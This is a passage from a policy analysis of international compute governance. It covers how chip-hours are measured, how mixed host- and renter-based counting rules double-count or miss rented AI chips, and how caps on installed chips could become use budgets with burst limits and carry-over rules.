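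Manufacturers' specifications can overstate the compute available for training. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which assumes the chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros. Most training cannot use this feature, and the usual figure of 989 trillion excludes it. A provider that used the larger number would double its customer's reported compute.

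No adjustment of this kind accounts for memory. Peak speed describes a chip whose data are always ready, but a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching data from memory while its arithmetic units wait. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, so an hour on one counts as 0.15 of a chip-hour. If Zakaria is right about how well the H20 runs finished models, a company serving users from H20s would provide at least as much service as it would from H100s but be counted as using less than a sixth of the compute.

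Google's engineers also object to measuring efficiency against peak operations, because some improvements make a program finish sooner but lower the share of peak it reaches. Instead, they estimate how long a job would take under ideal conditions and divide that by the actual time. The estimate requires knowing the structure of the customer's model, which a cloud provider normally can't inspect.

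The formula leaves out networking. In the example, 758 chips in one building with fast links produce the same number as 758 chips scattered over 50 sites, although the single cluster is much better for training a large model. The 2023 US executive order on AI accounted for networking by setting a two-part reporting threshold for clusters of 10^20 operations a second and network links of 100 gigabits a second. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, but the order's approach would work for a use budget. Providers could report chip-hours on large, tightly linked clusters separately.

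### How far the records can be trusted

Cloud billing records are the most dependable source available now. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI hardware and classes these records as deployable today. Their main weakness is that each provider's records cover only its own customers. Metering on the chip itself, which would count operations with a meter that the owner could not tamper with, still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips have it.

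Chips such as the H100 already contain counters that track operations. Ansari considers these the weakest basis for metering against a determined opponent, because they were designed for debugging and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* could not trace wasted energy to particular components because the counters vary between generations of chip. Ansari adds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical check.

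Even an honest and capable operator's records have gaps. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, analysed 185 days of hourly data from Alibaba on 155,410 chips. One hour was missing. Only 47% of the 78 million job records matched a second set of records about the same jobs, and the match rate jumped abruptly around day 108. Li concluded that the jump came from the data, not from a change in how Alibaba ran its clusters, and discarded the earlier period for part of the analysis. An auditor who saw a similar jump in a customer's use would need to rule out that it came from the data.

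Power readings are a poor substitute for telemetry. Li had no electricity meter and calculated power from utilisation data, and reasonable variation in the assumptions moved the average estimate for the whole fleet between about 46 and 69 megawatts. Converting power into operations would involve the same uncertainty. It would also tend to overstate the arithmetic done by chips serving users, since Li's central assumption is that these draw at least 43% of their rated power even when reported utilisation is low. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell from power use what chips are doing if a state is trying to hide it. A power reading could still disprove a claim that a large cluster had been switched off.

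A use budget might make the records less reliable. At present the provider wants to bill for every hour and the customer wants to pay for as few as possible, so each has a reason to check the other. Under a budget, both could gain by recording less compute than the customer used. Billed hours would probably remain more reliable than telemetry, because hiding them means hiding payments too, while a false utilisation reading doesn't affect the financial accounts.

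Scher and Thiergart describe a way to handle missing information in agreements that limit training runs. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, let inspectors verify it, and show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. They do not apply this to use budgets, but a similar rule for budgets could count every undocumented hour at peak speed. If the customer with 758 H100s documented 40% utilisation for nine-tenths of its hours and nothing for the rest, its total for the year would rise from 9.5 × 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Customers would then have a reason to let their providers collect the telemetry.

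## How mixed counting rules produce double counting and gaps

National totals can be wrong even if every provider measures its customers' compute accurately, because one state may count the chips on its territory while another counts the chips its companies use. No published proposal seems to calculate how large the resulting error would be. The algebra below does not come from a published source, and its examples use invented states and numbers.

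### The host-renter matrix

Let x(h, r) be the number of chip-hours that companies from state r use in a year on chips located in state h. These values form a matrix with a row for each host state and a column for each renter state. The diagonal cells, where h and r are the same state, hold domestic use, and the other cells hold cross-border rental.

Adding along state s's row gives its host-based total, and adding down its column gives its renter-based total:

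- Host-based total of s = Σ x(s, r), summed over all renters r
- Renter-based total of s = Σ x(h, s), summed over all hosts h

Both sets of totals add up the same cells, so the grand totals are equal. A state's domestic use appears in both its row and its column, so its host-based total minus its renter-based total equals the chip-hours it rents out minus those it rents in.

Suppose state H hosts 1,000,000 H100e and its providers rent 300,000 of them to companies from state R. State R hosts 500,000, which its own companies use. All the chips run all year, so each provides 8,760 chip-hours and the matrix can be written in millions of chips:

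| Chips standing in | Used by H's companies | Used by R's companies | Host-based total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| R | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Renter-based total | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The grand total of 1.5 million chips comes to about 13.1 billion chip-hours.

The two grand totals agree only if both leave out idle capacity. If H had another 100,000 chips waiting for customers, a count of installed chips would give it 1.1 million, but the extra chips would not appear in any renter's column. Official statistics tend to count installed capacity. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), China's also include capacity that is under construction or planned, and convert all of it into theoretical peak speed. These statistics are designed to show how much compute a region has, so they can include data centres that have no users yet.

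The states must also agree on whether to count a stock or a flow. Suppose R's companies rent the 300,000 chips only from October to December. They have 300,000 chips on 31 December, but their use over the year equals that of 75,000 chips running all year. If H subtracts 75,000 and R adds 300,000, the sum is 225,000 too high, even though both states say they count by renter.

### When two states choose different bases

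Domestic use counts once whichever basis a state chooses. A cross-border rental enters the host's total only if the host counts by location, and the renter's total only if the renter counts by use. With two states, there are four possible results:

| H counts by | R counts by | H's total | R's total | Sum | The 300,000 rented chips count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Host | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Once, for H |
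| Renter | Renter | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Once, for R |
| Host | Renter | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Twice |
| Renter | Host | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Not at all |

With many states, rentals between two states on the same basis still count once, so the error comes only from rentals between the two groups:

Declared total = true total + rentals from host-counting states to renter-counting states − rentals from renter-counting states to host-counting states

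The last two terms can cancel. One pair of states might double-count 300,000 chips while another pair misses 300,000, and the declared total would still be correct. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the states are using the same rules.

The error matters most when somebody uses the declarations to look for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owning company. They think much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Zakaria's central estimate of the compute that Chinese companies use abroad is also about a million H100e. If the host states counted those chips by location and China counted them by use, the declared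 total would be about a million too high, enough to hide a million secret chips from anyone comparing declarations with production. If the host states counted by use and China by location, nobody would declare those chips, and inspectors might search in vain for a million that seemed to be missing.

Physical searches could make up for only part of this. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10,000 H100e and may miss smaller ones, though they note that the figure rests on a single analysis. They also think a state might succeed in hiding a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

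### Records that already use different bases

Agreements could easily end up with records for counting compute both by host and by renter. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international control of AI. Seven include a register of where chips are, and five of those seven also include reports on how much compute companies use. A negotiator could build a host-based total from the register and something close to a renter-based total from the reports.

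The draft by Scher and colleagues contains both kinds of record. Its fifth article requires each state to register every cluster above 16 H100e in its jurisdiction, list the location, type and quantity of the chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. Its fourth article requires each state to report training runs above 10^22 FLOP by "any entity within its jurisdiction". The draft does not say whether this covers a company that trains a model on rented chips abroad.

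International law supports either reading. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* explains that a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct on its territory (the territorial principle) and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad (the nationality principle). If a company from R trains a model in H, H can claim jurisdiction over the run under the territorial principle and R under the nationality principle. Both states might report the run, or neither might, because each expects the other to.

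This ambiguity would matter little under the draft. The limits apply to individual training runs, so two reports of the same run are easy to recognise as duplicates. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve the run at the facility, which makes it harder for a run to go unreported. The ambiguity would matter more if a later agreement added up the reports into national totals.

The US rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, while a planned Malaysian law would record the same chips by location. Data centres in Malaysia would disclose their electricity consumption and how many AI chips they import. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the chip declarations would cover only chips subject to US export controls. The responsible minister said his ministry did not yet have details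 from operators about their customers in China. Malaysia could therefore total those chips, but could not yet divide the total among the states renting them.

A state may also change its counting basis. If H switched from counting by host to counting by renter, its total would fall from 1.0 million to 0.7 million without any chips moving. American export controls have changed in a comparable way. WilmerHale calls the new rule a significant policy shift from earlier advice that selling computing capacity was not covered, but the Bureau of Industry and Security maintains that the restriction has applied since 2023, National Law Review reports. If a state similarly claimed that its new counting basis had already applied in earlier years, the other parties would have to recalculate its past totals before they could see any trend.

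### States outside the agreement

A state outside the agreement declares nothing, so some compute goes uncounted even if all members use the same basis. The example now includes such a state, N, which hosts 300,000 chips. Its own companies use 100,000 of them, and companies from R rent the other 200,000. N's companies also rent 100,000 chips in H, which leaves 600,000 for H's own companies.

| Chips standing in | Used by H's companies | Used by R's companies | Used by N's companies | Host-based total |
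|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| R | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| N | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Renter-based total | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

If H and R both count by host, they declare 1.5 million chips and miss all the chips in N, including the 200,000 that R's companies use there. If they both count by renter, they declare 1.6 million, which includes those 200,000 but misses the 100,000 that N's companies use in H. Neither basis includes the 100,000 chips that N's companies use at home.

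When states use different counting rules, their combined total can be too high or much too low. If H counts by host and R by renter, they declare 2.0 million chips, 0.2 million more than there are in all three states. If H counts by renter and R by host, they declare 1.1 million and miss 0.7 million, more than they would miss if both used the same rule.

A renter-based total also rests on weaker evidence when N is the host, because N's providers have no duty to report to the agreement. R would have to rely on what its own companies say they rent, perhaps checked against their payments abroad. When N is the renter, the agreement covers H's providers, and their records would show the sales.

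If members cap their host-based totals, their companies can avoid the caps by using compute hosted in a non-member state. Something similar seems to have happened under US export controls. According to National Law Review, after Washington tightened limits on chip sales to China, demand fell there and rose in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly cited among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. The article attributes this mainly to data centres selling compute to Chinese customers, but accepts that some of the chips were probably smuggled into China. The import figures alone cannot show how much of the increase was for rental.

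A renter-based cap has the opposite weakness, because companies from non-member states can rent chips in member states without adding to any member's total. The draft by Scher and colleagues would presume against selling chips to non-members but would not stop them from renting chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing. A ban on such rentals appears only as an optional further step. Koopmanschap and Barten list the draft as the only one of their eight proposals with restrictions on cloud access for non-members, which slightly overstates what it requires.

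The draft's ban on chip sales affects which of the two problems would be larger. If members refuse to sell chips to non-members, non-members will have few modern chips to rent out after some years, and a host-based count will miss less. A renter-based count would still miss whatever non-members rented from members. If an agreement let members sell chips freely, non-member hosts would probably be the larger problem.

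### Resellers

The matrix assumes that each chip-hour has one user, but contracts often pass through intermediaries. In the two-state example, a company in a third state, S, might rent the 300,000 chips from H's provider and rent them on to a company from R. If S declares everything its companies rent, H declares 0.7 million chips, S declares 0.3 million and R declares 0.8 million. The total is 1.8 million, which counts the resold chips twice even though all three states count by renter.

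S can correct this by subtracting what its companies rent out:

Renter-based total = compute hosted + compute rented in − compute rented out

For S this gives 0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. But the subtraction can create a gap if R relies on reports from foreign providers instead of asking its own companies. H's provider reports a customer in S, S correctly subtracts the resale, and nobody tells R about the 300,000 chips, so the declared total is 1.2 million. To avoid both errors, S has to subtract the resale from its total and R has to add it to its own for the same period.

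The company that owns the building may know even less than the provider. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre of the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix is a Malaysian subsidiary of Singapore-based Megaspeed International. The Straits Times reports that Malaysian authorities are still verifying matters concerning Speedmatrix.

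If the New York Times report is right, the chips count toward Malaysia when counted by location or by the provider's residence, toward Singapore when counted by the provider's parent, and toward China when counted by final user. An analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research told the newspaper that a colocation company that only rents out space deals with its tenant and may have little idea who the tenant's customers are. He said that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements and that nobody had previously required them to disclose their customers.

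### Customers with a foreign parent

Even states that agree to count by renter can disagree about which state a customer belongs to. Suppose now that the renter of the 300,000 chips in H is a subsidiary in state Q whose ultimate parent is headquartered in R. Q's companies use no other chips.

| H counts by | Q counts by | R counts by | H's total | Q's total | R's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
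| Host | Host | Host | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Customer's residence | Customer's residence | Customer's residence | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ultimate parent | Ultimate parent | Ultimate parent | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Host | Customer's residence | Ultimate parent | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Ultimate parent | Ultimate parent | Customer's residence | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

In the fourth row, the rented chips count three times. The Norwegian cluster that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary uses would be counted this way if Norway counted by host, Singapore by residence and China by parent. Its roughly 4,000 H100e would then appear as roughly 12,000. In the last row, H and Q both assign the chips to R, and R assigns them to Q, so none of the three counts them.

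The US rule avoids such gaps because it restricts a company that meets either test and also covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review explains. This works for a restriction, because a company that meets both tests is still restricted only once. But in a count, a company with its headquarters in Beijing and a parent in Tokyo would add to China's total under one test and to Japan's under the other, so a count needs a rule that assigns each customer to exactly one state.

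The provider's home state could also claim the compute. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* finds that American companies operate 18% of the data-centre projects in its sample outside the United States, but 48% by investment value. If the United States counted everything its companies operate while the host states counted by location, nearly half the compute in that sample could be counted twice. This estimate is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for compute and includes projects that companies had announced but not built.

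### Why each state prefers the smaller total

If a state subject to a cap could choose its counting basis, it would prefer the one that gives it the smaller total. A state that rents out more than it rents in would therefore count by renter, and a state that rents in more than it rents out would count by host. In the two-state example, H would declare 0.7 million instead of 1.0 million, and R would declare 0.5 million instead of 0.8 million. Neither total depends on the other state's choice, so neither state needs to predict what the other will do. Together they would declare 1.2 million, the lowest of the four possible sums.

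The same happens with any number of states. If every state declares the smaller of its two totals, the shortfall is half the sum of the differences between each state's two totals. In the example, this is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3 million. If states acted on this motive alone, the declared total would never be too high. The shortfall depends on net rental, so it would be small among states that rent out about as much as they rent in, even if they traded a lot of compute.

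The gap can also grow. Suppose the agreement caps H at 0.7 million chips and R at 0.5 million, and H's providers then install another million chips for customers from R. H subtracts the new chips because foreign companies use them, and R doesn't count them because they are abroad. R's companies now use 1.8 million chips instead of 0.8 million. The true total has risen from 1.5 to 2.5 million, but both states are still at their caps. Companies that wanted more compute would have a strong incentive to arrange their rentals between such pairs of states.

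Double counting discourages renting across borders, while a gap encourages it. If H counts by host and R by renter, each chip that R's company rents in H uses up part of both states' caps. The same chip would count only once if the company bought it and installed it in R. Providers in H would therefore lose customers. Both states would have a reason to complain, whereas a gap gives each of them room under its cap.

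H and R would still object to each other's choices if they were rivals. H wants to declare 0.7 million chips and wants R to declare 0.8 million, so it would probably propose that everyone count by renter. R would propose that everyone count by host, which gives 1.0 million for H and 0.5 million for R. Either proposal would count every chip once, so the dispute would be over which state has to fit the 300,000 rented chips under its cap.

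China might prefer to count compute by host, and Malaysia by renter. The chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia would then count toward neither country. With Zakaria's central estimates, counting by host would reduce China's total from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million, ignoring foreign customers of Chinese data centres. China's official statistics already count by location, but they were designed for planning infrastructure and are not evidence of a negotiating position. Malaysia hosts compute for both American and Chinese companies, and data centres made up 35% of the investment approved there between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times. A host-based cap could restrict that industry, so Malaysia would probably prefer to count by renter.

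It is harder to predict what the United States would want. American providers serve many foreign customers, but American developers also rent compute abroad, and nobody has published the net figure.

A state would benefit from a high base-year total if an agreement set its cap as a percentage of its compute in that year. H would then count by host and declare 1.0 million chips, and R would count by renter and declare 0.8 million. The sum of 1.8 million would count the rented chips twice. If both states could switch their counting basis afterwards, H's total would drop to 0.7 million and R's to 0.5 million. With caps at 100% of the base year, each could then add 300,000 chips at home for its own companies without exceeding its cap. To prevent this, the agreement would have to fix the counting basis before any state declared its base-year total.

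## Turning a cap on installed chips into a budget of use

An agreement that counted by renter would have to convert the stock caps in the two-state example into use budgets. The conversion is a single multiplication, but a use budget lacks the limit that a stock cap automatically puts on how fast a state can use compute, so the parties would have to restore that limit. No published proposal seems to attempt this. The worked figures below use inputs from published sources, but the calculations are not from those sources.

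### What the proposals limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which four set numerical limits on computing and four concentrate on verification. The four that set limits are the draft by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Depending on the limit, activity above it is banned or needs a licence or monitoring.

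| Proposal | Training runs: ban above | Training runs: licence or monitoring above | Speed: ban above | Speed: licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100e) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100e) |
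| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100e) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100e) |

None of these limits sets a total for a state, so none requires deciding which state a rented chip counts toward. Two of the eight proposals also cap chip production, but those caps limit how many chips exist, not who uses them.

Scher and colleagues' draft would require some owners of small clusters to move their chips into larger, monitored data centres. Those owners would keep using the chips over the network, as cloud customers already do, but the draft doesn't credit this use to any state.

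A use budget converts a number of chips into an amount of computing. The draft does the reverse to justify its limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation on 8-bit numbers, at which 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

### The conversion

The formula is:

Budget = chips × hours in the period × reference utilisation

The parties write a reference utilisation into the agreement. This is the percentage of the capped chips' peak output that they expect companies to use, so the budget is in chip-hours at full speed.

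The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is a useful example because it set a total for each country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted the world into three tiers. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), 18 close allies could buy as many advanced chips as they wanted, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country, from Switzerland to Yemen, had a cap. The caps never applied, because the Commerce Department announced on 12 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued interim final rule on export controls*, 2025).

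Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, give the cap as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. At a reference utilisation of 50%, this becomes:

50,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.5 = 219 million chip-hours a year

In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. CSIS notes that the rule put the frontier of AI development at 10^26 FLOP per training run, so one year's budget would cover almost eight such runs.

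Countries could hold more chips than the cap's round number. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that only exports from 1 January 2025 would count, so the chips a country already had were left out. Goujon and colleagues add that chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, did not count, and that a country could double its cap by aligning its own controls with America's.

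The rule also exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). Thirty buyers using the whole exemption would have imported as many chips in one year as the country's three-year allocation. A negotiator converting such a cap into a budget of use would have to decide whether to add the exempt chips and the older ones.

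When the stock of chips is growing, the formula also needs to use the average number of chips over the period. A country that filled its allocation at a steady pace over three years would have had 25,000 of the new chips on average, not 50,000. A budget of 219 million chip-hours from the first year would give it twice the use that its imports could have supported at 50% utilisation.

### Which state the budget belongs to

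The formula changes the unit of the limit but doesn't determine which state the limit applies to. The Diffusion Rule counted chips in three ways, none of which depended on who rented them.

BIS counted chips imported under ordinary licenses against the host country's allocation. A company could also apply to become a "national validated end user" by meeting security requirements. Its later imports counted against its own allocation in that country instead of the country's. CSIS puts the ceiling for such a company at about 100,000 H100e by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027, more than six times the country's own allocation.

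American cloud companies had a third route. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a "universal validated end user", and its chips then stayed outside every country's allocation. Instead, the rule limited how it spread them:

- It had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in the United States and the 18 allies.
- It could put no more than 7% in any one country in the capped tier.
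- If it was based in the United States, it had to keep at least half there.

Because these limits were percentages, they allowed larger companies more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of these had counted toward its total, Google could have placed 350,000 in a single capped country, seven times that country's own allocation. CSIS thought that Oracle, a smaller provider, would probably exceed its 7% limit with a planned investment of $6.5 billion in Malaysia.

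The renter's nationality mattered only for the largest models. Under the text in AGORA, a cloud provider had to treat a request for help training a model above the rule's threshold as a warning sign if the customer or its ultimate parent was based outside the United States and the 18 allies. This restricted such transactions but did not add the customer's use to any country's total.

Renter-based counting would have made a difference in Malaysia, where CSIS expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027. If a Malaysian company had imported chips under an ordinary licence and rented them to ByteDance, those chips would have used up Malaysia's allocation. A renter-based budget would have counted the same use toward China and left Malaysia's budget for Malaysian companies.

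The two-state example shows how large such a shift can be. H has a cap of 1,000,000 chips and R a cap of 500,000, and R's companies rent 300,000 of the chips in H. At 50% utilisation, the caps become budgets of 4.4 billion chip-hours a year for H and 2.2 billion for R. But R's companies use 800,000 chips in total, or 3.5 billion chip-hours a year, so R would be over its annual budget by 1.3 billion from the start, while H would have 1.3 billion to spare. To keep the limits as tight as before for each state, the parties would have to base the budgets on what each state's companies use, not on the chips on its territory.

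### Bursts

A stock cap limits speed as well as total use, because a state with 50,000 chips can never run more than 50,000 at once. A use budget has no such limit if companies can rent more chips abroad. The year's 219 million chip-hours would be enough to run about 304,000 chips for 30 days at full utilisation, or about 608,000 at 50%.

Renting that many chips for a month would be difficult but probably possible. King's upper estimate of commercial rental capacity is about 9 million H100e, and 304,000 is about 3% of that. Tencent has reportedly leased 100,000 chips from Oracle in one deal.

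An agreement therefore needs a burst limit, a maximum number of chips that a state's companies may use at once. The table applies three possible limits to the annual budget of 219 million chip-hours, assuming all chips run at full speed on 16-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, every time in the table would double.

| Burst limit (H100e) | Shortest time to spend the year's budget | Shortest time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
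|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 183 days | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 91 days | 12 days |
| 304,000 | 30 days | 4 days |

With a burst limit of 50,000, the state's companies could do no more at any moment than under the original stock cap, and they would have to stop after half a year if they ran every chip at full speed. A higher limit would let a laboratory finish a large training run sooner and use less compute for the rest of the year, but it would also give other states less time to notice an unexpected run. Similarly, large electricity customers often pay one charge for the energy they use and another for their highest rate of use.

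A burst limit is harder to check than a budget, because adding up each provider's peak can overstate the combined peak. If a company uses 30,000 chips in Norway in the morning and 30,000 in Malaysia at night, its peak is 30,000, but the two providers' peaks add up to 60,000. Somebody would have to combine the providers' records hour by hour.

The reports would also have to arrive quickly. If cloud companies were audited twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, a 30-day burst in January might go undetected until July.

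### The length of the period and carry-over

Shorter periods limit bursts too. If the parties split the annual budget into 12 equal parts, each month would have 18.25 million chip-hours, or about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is not enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. But a company could use one month's budget in the last days of March and the next in the first days of April, for a total of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A rolling limit covering any 30 consecutive days would prevent this. Short periods are inconvenient for honest users, because a laboratory's demand rises when it trains a large model and falls afterwards.

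The Diffusion Rule set a single three-year period for ordinary imports. CSIS points out that a country that used its whole allocation in 2025 could import nothing more under it until after 2027. Converted in the same way, the three-year allocation comes to 657 million chip-hours. Without a burst limit, that would be enough to run more than 900,000 chips for 30 days.

The parties also have to decide what happens to unused budget. Suppose a state's companies use only half of their 219 million chip-hours in each of the first two years. If the state can carry everything forward, it will have 438 million in the third year, enough to run 608,000 chips at full speed for 30 days. Under a burst limit of 100,000 chips, using that many chip-hours would take at least half a year. A burst limit therefore makes unlimited carry-over much less dangerous, though the companies could still use the saved hours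 to train a larger model than a single year's budget would allow.

If unused budget expired, companies would have a reason to use it up in December on work they would otherwise skip. A state might also want its companies to use the full amount so that nobody could cite their low use to argue for a smaller budget. One compromise is to let a state carry forward a fixed share. If the share were 10%, the state could carry about 22 million chip-hours into the next year.

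Borrowing from future years is riskier than saving, because a state could use several years' budget on one project and then leave the agreement before making up the excess.

A use budget could follow the Diffusion Rule's treatment of national validated end users, whose ceilings were cumulative and, according to Goujon and colleagues, rose every quarter from about 40,000 H100e at the start of 2025. The budget could add 54.75 million chip-hours to a state's cumulative limit each quarter. The state could save unused hours for later quarters but could not borrow from future ones.

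### Reference utilisation and idle reservations

A higher reference utilisation makes the budget larger. For 50,000 chips, 30% gives 131 million chip-hours a year and 70% gives 307 million. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, which is only a partial precedent because they were estimating how fast unmonitored chips could break the rules. A high figure is cautious for that purpose, but in a budget it lets companies do more.

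The reference utilisation also has to match what the providers measure. If they measure operations, a company whose chips reach 45% of peak output could run about 56,000 chips all year on a budget of 219 million chip-hours. A company at the 11% that The Information reported for xAI could run 227,000. If providers report billed hours instead, the same budget covers only 25,000 chips reserved all year, because idle hours count too. A budget in billed hours should use a reference utilisation of 100%, which gives 438 million chip-hours, enough to reserve 50,000 chips all year.

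A budget based on measured operations does not count reserved chips that stand idle. A company could reserve 300,000 chips, leave them idle for 11 months, and use almost none of its budget, yet still be able to start a very large training run at short notice. Counting every reserved hour against the budget would discourage this, but it would also penalise companies that keep spare chips for busy periods or breakdowns.

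The two limits may work better if they apply to different quantities. The burst limit could count the chips a customer has reserved, which contracts and invoices record fairly reliably. The budget could count how much the customer uses them. An idle reservation would then count toward the burst limit but not the budget. For customers who rent by the hour without a reservation, the burst limit could count the chips the provider has allocated to them.

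### Better chips and better algorithms

CSIS argues that the Diffusion Rule's caps would have become tighter as chips improved. The TPP of 50,000 H100s equals that of about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 GB300s, both later Nvidia models, and CSIS expected the number of chips to halve again by 2027. But the computing power allowed would stay the same, so the cap would become tighter only relative to what the leading companies were using.

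A budget in H100-equivalents also allows the same amount of computing as chips improve. If the parties counted hours of physical chips instead, the budget would allow more computing as companies replaced old chips with new ones. If performance doubled every 1.9 years, the rate that CSIS quotes from Epoch AI, the same number of hours would allow about three times as much computing after three years.

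The parties would still have to agree on how many H100s each new chip counts as. CSIS's figures imply that a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, while Zakaria uses 2.5, so the annual budget would allow either 96 million or 88 million hours on B200s. The parties might also want to account for memory. Scher and colleagues would apply their limit of 16 H100e to speed or memory, so a cluster with slow arithmetic but a lot of memory can exceed it. A budget could similarly count each hour by the chip's speed or memory, whichever equals more H100s.

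Better algorithms are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the models' ability constant, the budget would have to fall from 219 million chip-hours to 73 million after one year and 24 million after two. Progress is also uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of improvement on its own, so a schedule of fixed cuts could fall behind without warning.

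Stock caps have this problem too, but a budget is easier to cut because nobody has to remove any chips. Leaving the chips in place is also a weakness. After two years, the state in the example would be allowed to use less than 6% of the capacity of its 50,000 chips but would still have all of them.

### Unused chips as a reserve

The main objection to use budgets is that a state can switch on its unused chips. Suppose two states each have a budget of 438 million chip-hours a year. One has 100,000 chips running at 50% utilisation, and the other has a million running at 5%. Both comply with the agreement. If both then abandoned it and ran all their chips at 50%, the first would need 234 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and the second would need 23 days. Two of the proposals would ban training runs above that level.

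Buildings are also easier to verify than chip use. Satellites can find facilities of 10,000 H100e because, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, these need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of that size. Satellite images can't show who rented the chips or for how many hours.

One reply is that an agreement can count both installed chips and their use. Most of the proposals already include a register of where chips are, and a budget would add to it. The other parties would then know that the second state had a million chips, even though its reported use was small. They could also set a stock cap high enough to leave room for renting out chips, and use the budget as the tighter limit.

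Inspectors could also keep the surplus switched off. Under the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe, operators power down chips when nobody can be sure what they are doing, and inspectors continuously check that they stay off. Because the chips sit in known facilities, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one place. If the second state kept 900,000 of its chips off, it could not use them without restarting them in view of the inspectors.

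This gives a warning but does not slow a breakout. Scher and colleagues consider a similar objection to their draft, which lets existing chips survive. They accept that if states destroyed the chips and dismantled the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI models, and they rely on verification and a willingness to enforce the rules. They also note that chips in a few known places are easier to disable. Whether a few weeks' warning is enough depends on how quickly the other parties could act, and no budget formula can determine that.

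The objection is weaker for rented chips than for chips at home. If the agreement collapsed, a host state could cut off foreign customers or take over the machines, so idle chips on its territory are mainly a reserve for the host. The renting state could count on them only while the provider and the host cooperated. A stock cap on the host's territory would limit the host's reserve but do little to limit what a foreign company could rent. A use budget with a burst limit addresses the larger risk when a state's companies rent most of their compute abroad, but a use budget alone would be a poor substitute for a stock cap if the state had a million idle chips at home.

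## What providers must know about their customers

Nobody can enforce a use budget or a burst limit without knowing which customers belong to which state. The provider is usually best placed to find out, because it signs the contract, sends the invoices and can cut off access. For decades, many governments have required banks to check who their clients are and who owns them, a practice called know-your-customer (KYC). The main proposals for checking cloud customers borrow from this practice, but they were meant to catch dangerous or forbidden customers, and counting use by state requires somewhat different information.

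### The fields a count needs

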